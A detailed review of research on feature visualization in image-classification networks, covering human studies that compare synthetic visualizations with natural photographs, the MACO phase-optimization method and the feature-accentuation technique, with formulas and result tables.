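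Several features of the task limit how much references can help. The square has a fixed size and shape, so it can't cover a small feature or one that appears all over the image well. The difference in activation between the two copies also varies widely between questions, and people tended to do better when it was larger. If the two squares have nearly the same effect, even a perfect understanding of the unit would barely help. Accuracy varied much more between units than between types of reference. One easy unit appeared to respond to something yellow and black that was clearly visible in the references and queries, while people did worse than chance on a unit in the second block.

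It is also unclear how often participants had to work out whether a unit responds to eyes or to whole faces. The experimenters positioned the squares according to their effect on the activation and did not try to separate features that usually occur together. If a unit responds to eyes, and one square covers a dog's head while the other covers grass, a participant who thinks the unit responds to the whole face will still answer correctly. Visualizations might isolate causes better than photographs do, but such questions would not reveal that advantage. A more precise version of the task would use photographs where one square covers the eyes and the other covers the muzzle.

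Even so, the result counts against the strong claim that visualizations give people an understanding of causes that photographs can't. Visualizations should have had an advantage on this task, but they showed none.

The occlusion result is harder to interpret alongside the activation-prediction task. Nine of the 18 units in the occlusion experiment were also in the online repetition of that task, where photographs had a large advantage. The type of reference mattered a great deal when people chose between two different photographs, but apparently not at all when they chose between two copies of the same one. The published results fit two explanations. People may have matched photographs by resemblance in the first case, which is impossible when both queries show the same scene. Or photographs may convey more about the unit, and the occlusion task is too insensitive to detect the difference.

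Geirhos and colleagues later wrote that the 2020 and 2021 papers both found photographs more interpretable than visualizations. That is true of the activation-prediction task, including when it was repeated online, but not of the occlusion results from online participants.

### Adding visualizations to a full set of photographs

No published study appears to have shown natural exemplars and visualizations together on the activation-prediction task. Borowski and colleagues showed them in separate conditions, as did the online repetition. When Fel and colleagues ran a version of the occlusion task in 2023, they compared visualizations only with each other and with a condition that had no reference images.

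Showing both sets might help on some units. In Experiment I, visualizations seemed the better guide to some channels and photographs to others, so someone who had both sets and knew which to trust might do well on both kinds of channel. But it is hard to know which to trust. People were more confident with photographs, so when the two sets suggested different answers they would probably follow the photographs, and the visualizations would change few decisions. The occlusion experiment provides slight evidence for this, since people who saw the mixed display gave answers relatively similar to those of people who saw only photographs.

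The standard version of the activation-prediction task also leaves limited room for improvement, since participants scored 92% in the laboratory with photographs alone. The harder version from 2023, which uses less extreme query images, would leave more room for visualizations to help.

Any such experiment would have to account for people answering by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this shortcut in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit. Without this shortcut, people should have been guessing, but they chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. People could use the same shortcut with a mixed display, so a fair comparison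 would need identical weakly activating images in every condition.

More recent studies have shown both kinds of image together for other purposes. In the *VITAL* user study, 58 participants rated how well visualizations matched photographs shown with them. A high rating is reasonable evidence that a visualization isn't misleading, but weak evidence that it adds anything to the photographs, because a visualization that merely repeated their content would get the highest rating.

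The main experiments by Colin and colleagues are closer to how researchers use such images. For each unit, participants saw one visualization made with Fel and colleagues' method, nine photographs that strongly activate the unit, and a heatmap for each photograph marking where the unit responds. The units were directions found in six vision transformers by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into simpler components. Some participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the unit to respond, and others described in a sentence what it responds to. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Clicking on a spot with average activation scored 50, and clicking on the strongest spot scored 100. Median scores ranged from 71 for the least interpretable network to 86 for the most interpretable.

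This display added a visualization to a full set of exemplars, as a website would. But every participant saw all three kinds of image, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the visualization helped, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this. A promising test would be to use the clicking task with two groups, one seeing only the photographs and heatmaps and the other also seeing the visualization. Like the occlusion task, it tests whether people can tell where a unit responds, and the 15-point spread between networks suggests that it is sensitive to how well they understand the unit.

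The heatmaps may already give viewers much of the information that visualizations were supposed to provide. On a photograph of a dog, a heatmap can mark the eye and leave the rest of the face unmarked, so a viewer can tell which of them the unit responds to without a visualization. But it can't show whether the unit responds to the eye's round outline, its dark colour or the bright reflection in it. If visualizations add anything to good photographs, it is most likely this kind of detail.

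## Visualizations with the frequency content of photographs

The LENS website and the clicking experiment by Colin and colleagues use visualizations made with MACO (magnitude constrained optimization). Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* and tested it on people. They wanted a method that works on large recent networks, where the 2017 method by Olah and colleagues produces pictures that people can hardly interpret.

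The 2017 recipe favors low frequencies, but it doesn't stop high frequencies from building up. According to Fel and colleagues, getting good pictures from VGG, an older convolutional network, took about a dozen kinds of random transformation, and no number of them is enough for the newest designs. To find out why, they used the 2017 recipe to make ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer. They then averaged the strength of each frequency across the visualizations and did the same for the photographs in ImageNet. The visualizations had much more high-frequency energy than the photographs. Visualizations of VGG and LeNet, an even older network, did not have this excess.

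Fel and colleagues suspect that the head start for low frequencies stops working in very deep networks. The comparison shows an excess of high frequencies but doesn't establish that this is the cause. MACO removes the excess directly, whatever its cause.

### Magnitude and phase

Each Fourier coefficient of an image is a complex number, which can be written in two ways:

$$z = a + ib = r e^{i\varphi}.$$

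The magnitude, $r = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, is the strength of the wave. The phase, $\varphi$, is an angle that determines where the wave's crests fall. A coefficient of $3 + 4i$, for example, has a magnitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. The 2017 method adjusts $a$ and $b$, so each step can change both the strength and the position of a wave.

Two images can have identical Fourier magnitudes and still look different. For example, if brightness is measured relative to mid-grey, the four-pixel row (4, 0, 0, 0) has one bright pixel and three grey ones, while (2, 2, −2, 2) has one dark pixel and three bright ones. In both rows, all four Fourier coefficients have a magnitude of 4. The rows differ only in their finest wave, which is shifted by half a cycle in the second row, swapping its crests and troughs.

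In photographs, phase contains most of the information people need to recognize an object. If a computer combines the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, viewers usually recognize the second. Fel and colleagues cite several studies for this, going back to a 1981 article by Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim. However, the title of a 2004 article by Nathalie Guyader and colleagues, which they also cite, describes rapid scene categorization as an amplitude-based process (amplitude is another word for magnitude). People may therefore use magnitudes to tell a beach from a city at a glance, but still need phases to recognize a particular object.

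### Optimizing only the phases

MACO gives every visualization the average magnitudes of natural images and lets the optimizer change only the phases. In the notation used for the 2017 recipe, it looks for

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big],$$

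where $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of photographs such as ImageNet and $|\mathcal{F}(x)|$ contains the magnitudes of photograph $x$. The method discards the phases before it averages. Otherwise, waves with crests in different places would largely cancel out.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the average magnitude of every frequency over the photographs. This takes one pass, and the result works for any unit in any network that takes images of the same size.
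2. Choose starting phases.
3. Combine the phases with the fixed magnitudes and convert the result to pixels.
4. Apply two random transformations. One cuts out a piece of the image, averaging 25% of its size, and enlarges it. The other adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel value.
5. Compute the unit's activation and trace the gradient back through the pixels to the phases.
6. Adjust the phases to raise the activation, and return to step 3.

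Fel and colleagues ran 256 steps, a tenth of the number in the 2017 recipe. Their optimizer adjusts half as many numbers and uses no penalty on high frequencies, so there is no penalty weight to choose.

MACO's constraint is much stricter than the 2017 weights, which made some images harder to reach but ruled none out. MACO allows only images that have exactly the average magnitude at every frequency, which excludes almost all images, including almost all real photographs. A photograph of a brick wall, for example, has unusually strong waves that match the spacing of the bricks.

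Matching the frequency content of photographs could be a disadvantage for some units. For example, the visualization of a unit that responds only to fine stripes must still contain the broad light and dark areas of an average photograph, because the optimizer can move these areas but can't remove them.

### The transparency mask

Feature visualizations often repeat the same pattern or contain material that has little to do with the unit. Viewers may focus on the wrong part, or on whatever fits what they already expected. MACO therefore includes an optional transparency mask that fades out the less important parts of the image.

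The mask needs almost no extra computation. To find out how the activation depends on the phases, the computer first has to find out how it depends on the pixels:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \varphi}.$$

The method saves the pixel gradients, $\partial f / \partial x$, at every step and averages them at the end. The picture stays opaque where the average is large, because the unit was sensitive to that part of the image throughout the optimization, and becomes transparent elsewhere. The mask does not affect the optimization.

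### Automatic scores

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method, which they ran with ten kinds of transformation, and with a method that optimizes pixels directly. With each method, they made one visualization for each of 500 ImageNet categories on each of three networks: two vision transformers (ViT and FlexiViT) and a convolutional network (ResNetV2). They computed three scores.

The plausibility score measures how far a visualization is from real photographs of its category, based on activations in the network's intermediate layers. A lower score is better, despite the name.

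The second score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares two whole sets of images. A separate network, Inception v3, processes both sets. The FID then compares the mean $\mu$ of each set's activations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the activations vary and which of them vary together:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

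$\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0, so lower is better here too.

The third score, transferability, is the share of visualizations that another network assigns to the intended category. Fel and colleagues used six other networks, including VGG16.

| Score | Network visualized | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
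| Plausibility (lower is better) | ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 |
| Plausibility (lower is better) | ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 |
| FID (lower is better) | ViT | 242 | 258 |
| FID (lower is better) | ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 |
| Recognized by VGG16 | ViT | 50% | 30% |
| Recognized by VGG16 | ResNetV2 | 90% | 20% |

MACO did better than both other methods on every score for all three networks, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. The FID fell by only 6% for ViT and 2% for ResNetV2, so by this measure MACO's images are still about as far from photographs as the older methods' images. The improvement in FID may also be unreliable. *VITAL* rescored both methods on five networks in 2025, and MACO had the lower FID on two and the higher on three.

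The large gains in transferability suggest that the visualizations are not just artefacts. If a noise pattern exploits a quirk of one network, six others are unlikely to classify it as a peacock. But a high score doesn't show that the picture explains the network it came from. An ordinary photograph of a peacock would also transfer well, and it contains no information about how any particular network recognizes peacocks.

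### Removing parts of the method

Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one after another, using FlexiViT. The last column of this table shows the activation of the output unit.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without cropping | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
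| 2017 method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| 2017 method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Within each method, the more plausible images activate the unit less. Removing both transformations from MACO more than doubles the activation and makes the images less like photographs. The synthetic images in the 2020 experiment activated their units about ten times more strongly than photographs did, so a more natural-looking image with lower activation may be closer to the conditions in which the unit normally works.

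The table also shows that natural magnitudes help little on their own. Without transformations, MACO has a slightly better plausibility score than the 2017 method but a slightly worse FID. Most of the improvement in FID comes from cropping. Because the unit receives only an enlarged piece of the image at each step, a pattern has to activate it at a larger scale and from almost any part of the image. That probably suppresses fine noise, but it also favors images that repeat the pattern everywhere.

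Frequency content alone therefore can't explain MACO's success. The fixed magnitudes may still be necessary, since the 2017 method gained much less from its ten kinds of transformation than MACO did from two.

### The experiment with people

In September 2023, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The experiment took about seven minutes and paid $1.40. It used the occlusion task that Zimmermann and colleagues designed in 2021, with several changes.

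Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups saw four visualizations of each unit in a two-by-two grid. The first group's were made with the 2017 method, the second's with MACO and its mask, and the third's with MACO without the mask. The fourth group saw no reference images. The two partly covered copies of a photograph appeared to the right of the grid, and participants had to pick the one that the machine "favored".

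The experiment used the output units for 19 ImageNet categories, including the Nile crocodile, the peacock, the llama, the cowboy boot, the computer mouse and broccoli. The experimenters tested each category on three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Every participant answered all 57 resulting questions in random order. Each category had three photographs, one per network, so nobody saw the same photograph twice. Participants first practised on six questions from two other categories. They learned whether their answers were right during practice but not during the main experiment.

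Fel and colleagues excluded 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance, which left 174. A score that low means about 21 or fewer correct answers out of 57. If everyone had guessed, only about six people would have scored so low, so some of the 17 probably misunderstood the question and chose the copy in which the important part was hidden. Excluding them is reasonable, but if more of them came from the MACO groups than from the other two, the exclusions would exaggerate MACO's advantage.

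### The differences between the groups

The paper gives its results as differences in log-odds. If the probability of a correct answer is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The statistical model accounted for some people doing better than others and some categories being easier.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
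| MACO with mask, over no references | 0.69 | 0.13 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO without mask, over no references | 0.92 | 0.13 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO with mask, over the 2017 method | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| MACO without mask, over the 2017 method | 0.66 | 0.13 | < 0.0001 |

As an illustration, suppose that someone without references answers 60% of questions correctly, a starting point borrowed from the 2021 experiment. The odds are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Adding 0.92 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.92} \approx 2.5$, which gives about 3.8, or 79% correct. This improvement of 19 percentage points would be far larger than the seven points that any kind of reference image achieved in 2021.

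The 2017 visualizations did not help significantly compared with no references, but this does not show that they are useless. Subtracting rows of the table puts their advantage at about 0.26, roughly twice the standard error of the other comparisons. That would be close to significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. In 2021, visualizations of the same type did help significantly, though for different units.

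The mask did not help either. People did slightly better without it, by about 0.23, but this difference was not significant. Fading out parts of a picture may remove context that helps viewers recognize the rest.

People found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks, ResNet50 (by 0.49) and VGG16 (by 0.35). These figures combine all four groups, including the one that saw no visualizations, so part of the difference may come from the covered photographs rather than the visualizations.

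Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models and the 2017 method does not, but their analysis is less specific. They considered a statistical model in which each method's benefit could vary between networks and a simpler one in which it was the same for all three. The two scored almost the same on a standard criterion for choosing between models (11,482 against 11,481, where lower is better), and the researchers used the simpler one. It shows a benefit across the three networks together, but it can't show how much MACO helped on the vision transformer alone.

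### Output categories and the position of the squares

The experiment is good evidence that MACO's pictures are more useful than the older ones. This fits the idea that people struggled with earlier visualizations partly because they looked so strange. However, none of the four groups saw natural exemplars, so the experiment can't show whether MACO's pictures are more useful than photographs.

MACO's win over the older visualizations doesn't show that it would beat photographs, even though photographs and the older visualizations tied on the occlusion task in 2021. That tie involved channels inside InceptionV1, while the 2023 experiment that MACO won used output units of other networks. If an output unit responds to peacocks, nine photographs of peacocks would tell a participant so immediately, and a visualization could hardly make it clearer.

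A participant in the MACO experiment could have done well if given the word "peacock" instead of pictures. The experiment therefore largely measured whether people can recognize the category in a visualization. That is a fair test of legibility, but researchers don't need feature visualization to find out which category an output unit stands for. They need it mostly for units inside the network, which have no names. Fel and colleagues also made MACO pictures of such units, from four blocks of FlexiViT, but did not include any in the experiment.

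Units inside a network may also be harder to explain with any picture. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons in ResNet50 and VGG16 with directions that an algorithm had extracted from the same layers. Across three experiments, 481 participants saw photographs that strongly activated a neuron or direction and had to find another photograph with the same visual pattern. They did consistently better with the directions, and the gap grew in deeper layers. One likely reason is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns. The output unit for broccoli should have less of this problem because it was trained to detect a single category.

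The squares were also placed differently than in the 2021 experiment, where one was placed where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Fel and colleagues first tried the 2021 placement in a pilot study with 42 people, and those who saw no references answered 83% of the questions correctly. The second square had often landed on the background, which made the right answer obvious. In the 2021 experiment, people without references had scored only 60%. The difference probably comes from the units, since anyone would guess that an output unit responds to the main object in a photograph, but a channel in the middle of a network may respond to something much less prominent.

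For the main experiment, they kept the first square and moved the second onto an object of another category or onto a different part of the same object. This was sensible, because a control group at 83% leaves little room for any method to show an advantage. The change also affected what participants needed to know. If one square covers a llama and the other a dog, participants only need to recognize that the unit responds to llamas. If one covers the llama's head and the other its back, they need to know which part matters to the network, and a good visualization might show them that even when the category's name would not. Separate results for the two types of question would better show what people learn from MACO.

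### How natural a visualization should look

Fel and colleagues caution that none of their automatic scores is sufficient by itself, and that "generating realistic images does not necessarily imply effective explanation of the neural networks". They also point out that realism can conflict with the purpose of a visualization. If a network relies on something it shouldn't, an informative picture of this may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images, and would then get a worse score.

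An unnatural picture can be informative. Some of the researchers' visualizations of a vision transformer contained phantom objects, which they interpret as a sign that the network largely ignores hue. They suggest that this comes from its training, since developers commonly alter training images to make a network less sensitive to hue. MACO constrains only the magnitudes, so these pictures could still contain objects that no photograph would. A method that forced its pictures to look natural in every respect might have hidden the network's apparent insensitivity to hue.

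MACO's pictures are not very natural either. They become more abstract as the network gets more complex, and the instructions for the 2023 experiment warned participants that the images "might look a little funky".

### Later tests with people

No later study appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with a group that saw natural exemplars. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), presents the same experiment, with the same four conditions and conclusions. The user study for *VITAL* compared two kinds of visualization, and participants rated MACO's pictures lower than those from the newer method.

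The 2024 experiments on neurons and directions could have included MACO, since Fel and four of his co-authors on the MACO paper took part in them. But the experiments used only photographs as references, in line with the 2020 protocol.

By contrast, Colin and colleagues used MACO in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* to visualize thousands of directions inside vision transformers. These directions are much closer than the 19 categories to the units that researchers need help with, but participants could always use photographs and heatmaps too. The welcome screen included a warning that the computer-generated visualizations "can look a little bizarre or unnatural".

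## Feature accentuation, which exaggerates a feature in a real photograph

MACO gives every visualization the average frequency content of photographs, but the result still shows only what a unit responds to in general. Researchers often need to know why the unit responded to a particular photograph, for instance when a network has misclassified it. In 2024, Chris Hamblin, Thomas Fel and three colleagues proposed a method for this in *Feature Accentuation*. It starts from the photograph and exaggerates whatever in it raises the unit's activation.

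The paper's running example is a photograph of an iguana that strongly activates several of InceptionV1's output units. A heatmap can show which parts of the photograph contribute to each unit's activation, but not what the network has recognized there. A visualization made from noise shows what a unit responds to, but a viewer may struggle to find anything like it in the iguana. Accentuation makes the iguana look more like one unit's category at a time, such as a terrapin, while keeping most of the photograph recognizable.

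Hamblin and colleagues also used the method to diagnose mistakes. A network classified a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck, and the accentuated version suggests that the network mistook the shop's wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. In an archery photograph classified as a chainsaw, the network seems to have mistaken the orange tips of the arrows for a handle and the grey shafts for a blade. These diagnoses are plausible, but an accentuated image directly shows only what would raise the activation further, not what caused it. Covering the curtain and checking whether the truck score falls would be a simple way to test the first diagnosis.

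### Starting from a photograph

Other researchers had already tried activation maximization with photographs as the starting point, but the results were disappointing. Without constraints on the image, unnatural shapes spread over the whole picture, as in Google's DeepDream images of 2015. If the optimization has to stay close to the original pixels, the activation rises but the picture looks the same, which makes it an ordinary adversarial example. Researchers had produced convincing changes only with networks trained to resist adversarial examples, or with the help of a second network that generates images.

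Hamblin and colleagues wanted a method that works on ordinary networks and needs no second network, so that whatever appears in the picture comes from the network under study. Their solution is a penalty on the distance between the new image and the seed image, measured inside the network instead of in pixels. Write $x_0$ for the seed image, $x_z$ for the image with Fourier coefficients $z$, and $h(x)$ for the list of all activations in a chosen early layer. With the averaging over random transformations $\tau$ made explicit, the method looks for

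$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ f\big(\tau(x_z)\big) - \lambda \,\big\lVert h\big(\tau(x_z)\big) - h\big(\tau(x_0)\big) \big\rVert \Big].$$

The first term is the unit's activation, as in the 2017 method. The second is the new penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a seed image, a unit and an early layer, and convert the seed image to Fourier coefficients.
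2. Cut 16 pieces of random size and position out of the current image, and cut the same 16 pieces out of the seed image.
3. Run all the pieces through the network. Record the unit's activation on each piece of the current image, and the distance in the early layer between that piece and its counterpart from the seed image.
4. Subtract $\lambda$ times the distance from the activation, and average over the 16 pairs.
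5. Trace the gradient of this average back to the coefficients, adjust them to raise it, and return to step 2.

A hundred steps are enough for feature accentuation, far fewer than in the 2017 method. The steps also have to be smaller, because a step size that works well when starting from noise can move a photograph so far from the original in the first few steps that it never returns.

The researchers also tried MACO's representation, fixing the magnitudes to those of the seed image. This gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast, so they kept the Fourier coefficients of the 2017 method.

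### Why distance in pixels fails

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. *Feature Accentuation* illustrates this with three grey patches. One is uniformly dark, one is uniformly a little lighter, and one has stripes alternating between the two shades.

In a row of four pixels, the dark patch could be (0, 0, 0, 0), the light patch (2, 2, 2, 2) and the striped patch (0, 2, 0, 2). The pixel distance between dark and light is $\sqrt{4 \times 2^2} = 4$, while the striped patch is $\sqrt{2 \times 2^2} \approx 2.8$ from each. By this measure, the striped patch lies between the two plain patches. But a person sees the striped patch as the odd one out and may be unable to tell the two plain patches apart.

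A simple edge detector, which subtracts each pixel from the next, turns both plain patches into (0, 0, 0) and the striped patch into (2, −2, 2). The distance between the plain patches falls to 0, and the striped patch is about 3.5 from both. The early layers of a trained network contain many filters that respond to edges, and Hamblin's group found that a striped patch is far from the plain ones in those layers.

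A pixel penalty therefore allows the optimizer to raise the activation considerably by covering the whole photograph, including the background, with faint patterns that hardly change any pixel value. In the paper's comparison, a pixel penalty produced such patterns. When the penalty was applied in an early layer instead, the background changed only smoothly, and the visible changes were concentrated on the relevant objects.

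### The strength of the penalty and the choice of layer

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose one change to the photograph would raise the activation by 6 but move the image a distance of 20 in the early layer, and another would raise it by 5 at a distance of only 5. Without a penalty, the first change scores higher. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the first scores $6 - 2 = 4$ and the second $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$, so the smaller change scores higher. At $\lambda = 2$, both scores are negative, so it is best to leave the photograph unchanged, which scores 0.

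Real accentuations behave in the same way. A very small $\lambda$ lets the picture depart from the photograph everywhere, and a very large one prevents any visible change, so useful values lie in between. To find them, Hamblin and colleagues accentuated 50 random photographs on InceptionV1 and VGG11 with values of $\lambda$ from one millionth to one million. The useful range differed between the two networks but varied much less between photographs, so a user can set $\lambda$ once for each network and layer.

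A program can also find the range without anyone looking at the pictures. The distance between the accentuated image and the seed image levels off at both extremes of $\lambda$, so the program can measure the two levels and search for a $\lambda$ that gives a distance between them. Someone still has to choose a value within the range, which affects how strongly the picture departs from the photograph. When the researchers compared layers and image representations, they tried six values of $\lambda$ for each and kept the most natural-looking picture. This is a reasonable way to compare methods at their best, but it favours pictures that please the viewer.

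The choice of layer matters because different layers discard different information. An early layer preserves most of the detail in a photograph, so an image that matches the photograph at that layer also looks like it. A deep layer responds in much the same way to many different-looking images. A penalty applied there can stay small even when the optimizer distorts the photograph heavily, and hallucinated shapes appear. The researchers used mixed3a, the first of InceptionV1's nine blocks, for most of their pictures, and other early layers gave similar results. On four other convolutional networks, they applied the penalty about a quarter of the way through.

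### The same crops for both images

The older methods also transform the image at random before each step, but in feature accentuation the penalty compares two images. If the network received a close-up of the iguana's head from the current image and the whole iguana from the seed image, the distance would be large even if the two full images were identical. The penalty would then reflect the random crop instead of the optimizer's changes.

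Cutting the same piece out of both images removes this problem, so any remaining distance comes from a real difference between them. It also compares the images at many scales, because a small piece fills the network's entire input and makes fine details count for more.

Small pieces make the accentuated features crisper, but using only small pieces produces tiny hallucinations throughout the picture that make sense in close-up but not as part of the whole photograph. Mixing small and large pieces at every step gave the best balance.

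### The mask, and the iguana that becomes a school bus

Starting from a photograph can mislead the viewer in a new way. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the iguana photograph towards the categories it activated least, including "school bus", and the photograph changed substantially. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana, when the iguana had actually suppressed the school bus unit.

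Accentuation barely alters a photograph that is already a near-perfect example of what a unit responds to, so a viewer may wrongly conclude that the feature is missing. A large change can mean that the feature is missing, so the amount of visible change doesn't show how strongly the unit responds to the original photograph.

The remedy is to add a heatmap of the original photograph and to show the accentuation only where the unit responded to something. An ordinary heatmap would not work, because software usually scales each one to its own highest and lowest values. Even an image that contains nothing relevant then gets a bright spot somewhere. Hamblin's group instead scale the values against those from a large collection of photographs. If $a$ and $b$ are a low and a high percentile of all the heatmap values in the collection, a location with the value $u$ has the opacity

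$$m(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \le a, \\[2pt] \dfrac{u - a}{b - a} & \text{if } a < u < b, \\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } u \ge b. \end{cases}$$

Suppose that $a = 2$ and $b = 10$. If the iguana picture's values for "school bus" run from 0 to 0.4, a scale fitted to that picture alone would make its strongest spot fully visible, but the shared scale hides the whole picture. If a photograph full of bananas has values from 9 to 12 for "banana", a scale fitted to it alone would hide its weakest areas. On the shared scale, even those areas have an opacity of $(9-2)/(10-2) \approx 0.88$, so the whole photograph is almost fully visible.

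The formula works with any heatmap. For output units, the researchers used Grad-CAM, a common technique that combines a layer's activations with their gradients. For a channel inside the network, they used the channel's own grid of activations, which shows where it responds. The quality of the heatmap limits the quality of the mask, and the user must choose the two percentiles.

### Activations inside the network

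In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary visualizations excite a network's output units through intermediate activations very different from those that photographs produce. *Feature Accentuation* applies a similar test. The researchers took 1,751 photographs that InceptionV1 classified correctly, from 50 random ImageNet categories, and accentuated each one towards its own category. For every layer, they then calculated how well the activations for an accentuated image correlated with those for photographs of the same category, leaving out the original photograph because it would obviously be similar.

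Ordinary visualizations again did badly on this measure. Accentuated images did at least as well as real photographs. On average, they correlated better with photographs of their category than those photographs correlated with each other, so Hamblin and colleagues call them "super-natural".

A score above that of real photographs sounds odd, but a simple model shows how exaggeration could produce it. Suppose that the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part that all photographs of the category share and an equally large part that is peculiar to the photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If accentuation doubles the shared part and leaves the rest alone, the correlation with another photograph becomes

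$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{(4 + 1)(1 + 1)}} \approx 0.63.$$

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, matters here too. With $\lambda = 0$, the activations drifted away from those of photographs and towards those of ordinary visualizations, even though the optimization began with a photograph. A very high $\lambda$ kept activations in the early layers close to natural but gave worse scores in the later layers, and a moderate value worked best. Moving the penalty to a different layer made only a small difference.

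This is good evidence that accentuation avoids the worst artefacts, at least for output units. The result is less surprising in the early layers, where the method explicitly rewards similarity to a photograph. The test also used the easiest case, in which the photograph already belongs to the category. Activations might well be much less natural when accentuating a school bus feature in a photograph of an iguana, or when accentuating a unit in the middle of the network.

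The result also complicates the claim that accentuation explains one particular photograph. Hamblin and colleagues note that the images with the best scores activate pathways that other photographs of the category also activate, rather than following their own seed image especially closely. An accentuated peacock may therefore reveal more about how the network processes a typical peacock than about why it recognized the one in the original photograph.

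A picture that explains a trained network should change when random numbers replace the network's weights, but some heatmap methods fail this test. The researchers tried it on accentuation by accentuating a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, towards four kinds of bird while randomizing more and more layers. The changes no longer led towards the intended birds, and eventually the penalty outweighed everything else and left the photograph unchanged, so the accentuations evidently depend on what the network has learned.

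### The human experiment

Hamblin and colleagues also tested accentuated images on people, with a natural exemplar as one of the alternatives. They used a version of the activation-prediction task with much more closely matched query images.

They randomly chose 50 units from mixed4e, the seventh of InceptionV1's nine blocks. Each unit was a channel at a single position, so the relevant input was only a part of a photograph, and all the images in the experiment were crops of that size. For every unit they recorded the activation at 49 positions in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which makes 2,450,000 activations. They then selected the images for the unit's single question:

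1. **The natural exemplar** was the crop with the highest activation of all.
2. **The target**, the image to be explained, was one of the 1,000 crops with the highest activation. Among these, the experimenters took the one least similar to the natural exemplar.
3. **The accentuated image** started from the target, with the penalty in mixed3a and $\lambda = 0.1$.
4. **The wrong answer** was the crop most similar to the target among those that did not activate the unit at all.
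5. **The right answer** was the crop with the highest activation among those about as similar to the target as the wrong answer was.

Similarity means the cosine similarity between the activations of all the channels in mixed4e, and "about as similar" means that the right and wrong answers' similarities to the target differed by at most 0.05. No two crops in a question came from the same photograph.

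This selection addresses the possibility that participants in the 2020 experiment matched photographs by resemblance. Both query images resemble the target equally, at least in the network's representation, so participants have to find the particular property that excites the unit.

The participants came from Prolific and earned $1 for about five minutes' work. One group saw the accentuated image, another saw the natural exemplar, and a third saw no explanation.

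| Explanation | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% |
| Natural exemplar | 97 | 55.9% |
| Accentuated image | 98 | 58.4% |

The groups add up to 293 people, although the paper gives a total of 298. The researchers may have excluded the missing five for unusual times or scores, but the paper describes 298 as the number left after exclusions.

People who saw no explanation did no better than guessing, so the query images alone did not reveal the answer. Accentuated images helped the most, and the paper reports a p-value of .021, but their advantage over real photographs was small. If everyone answered all 50 questions, the accentuation group got about 29 right on average and the photograph group about 28. This appears to reverse the 2020 result, since a computed image helped people slightly more than a real photograph did.

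### A weak form of natural exemplar

The photograph group had poor references because they saw only one image, whereas the earlier experiments usually showed nine. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people did much worse with a single photograph than with the full display of eighteen.

More importantly, the experimenters chose the target because it was unlike the natural exemplar, then chose both query images for their resemblance to the target. For example, one InceptionV1 channel responds to both cat faces and car bodies. If its highest activation comes from a car, the target will probably be a cat, and both query images will be cat-like. Participants in the photograph group would have to choose between two cat-like images after seeing a car, while those in the accentuation group would see a cat with its relevant features exaggerated.

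The choice suits the method's purpose. A picture of a car does little to help a researcher understand a unit's response to a cat, and the experiment shows that accentuation can do better in such cases. It does not show that accentuation beats photographs in general, because a researcher could instead look for other crops in the dataset that strongly activate the unit and resemble the target. The experimenters searched for one such crop to use as the correct answer. The natural comparison for an accentuated image would be several more of these crops shown side by side, but no group in the experiment saw such a set.

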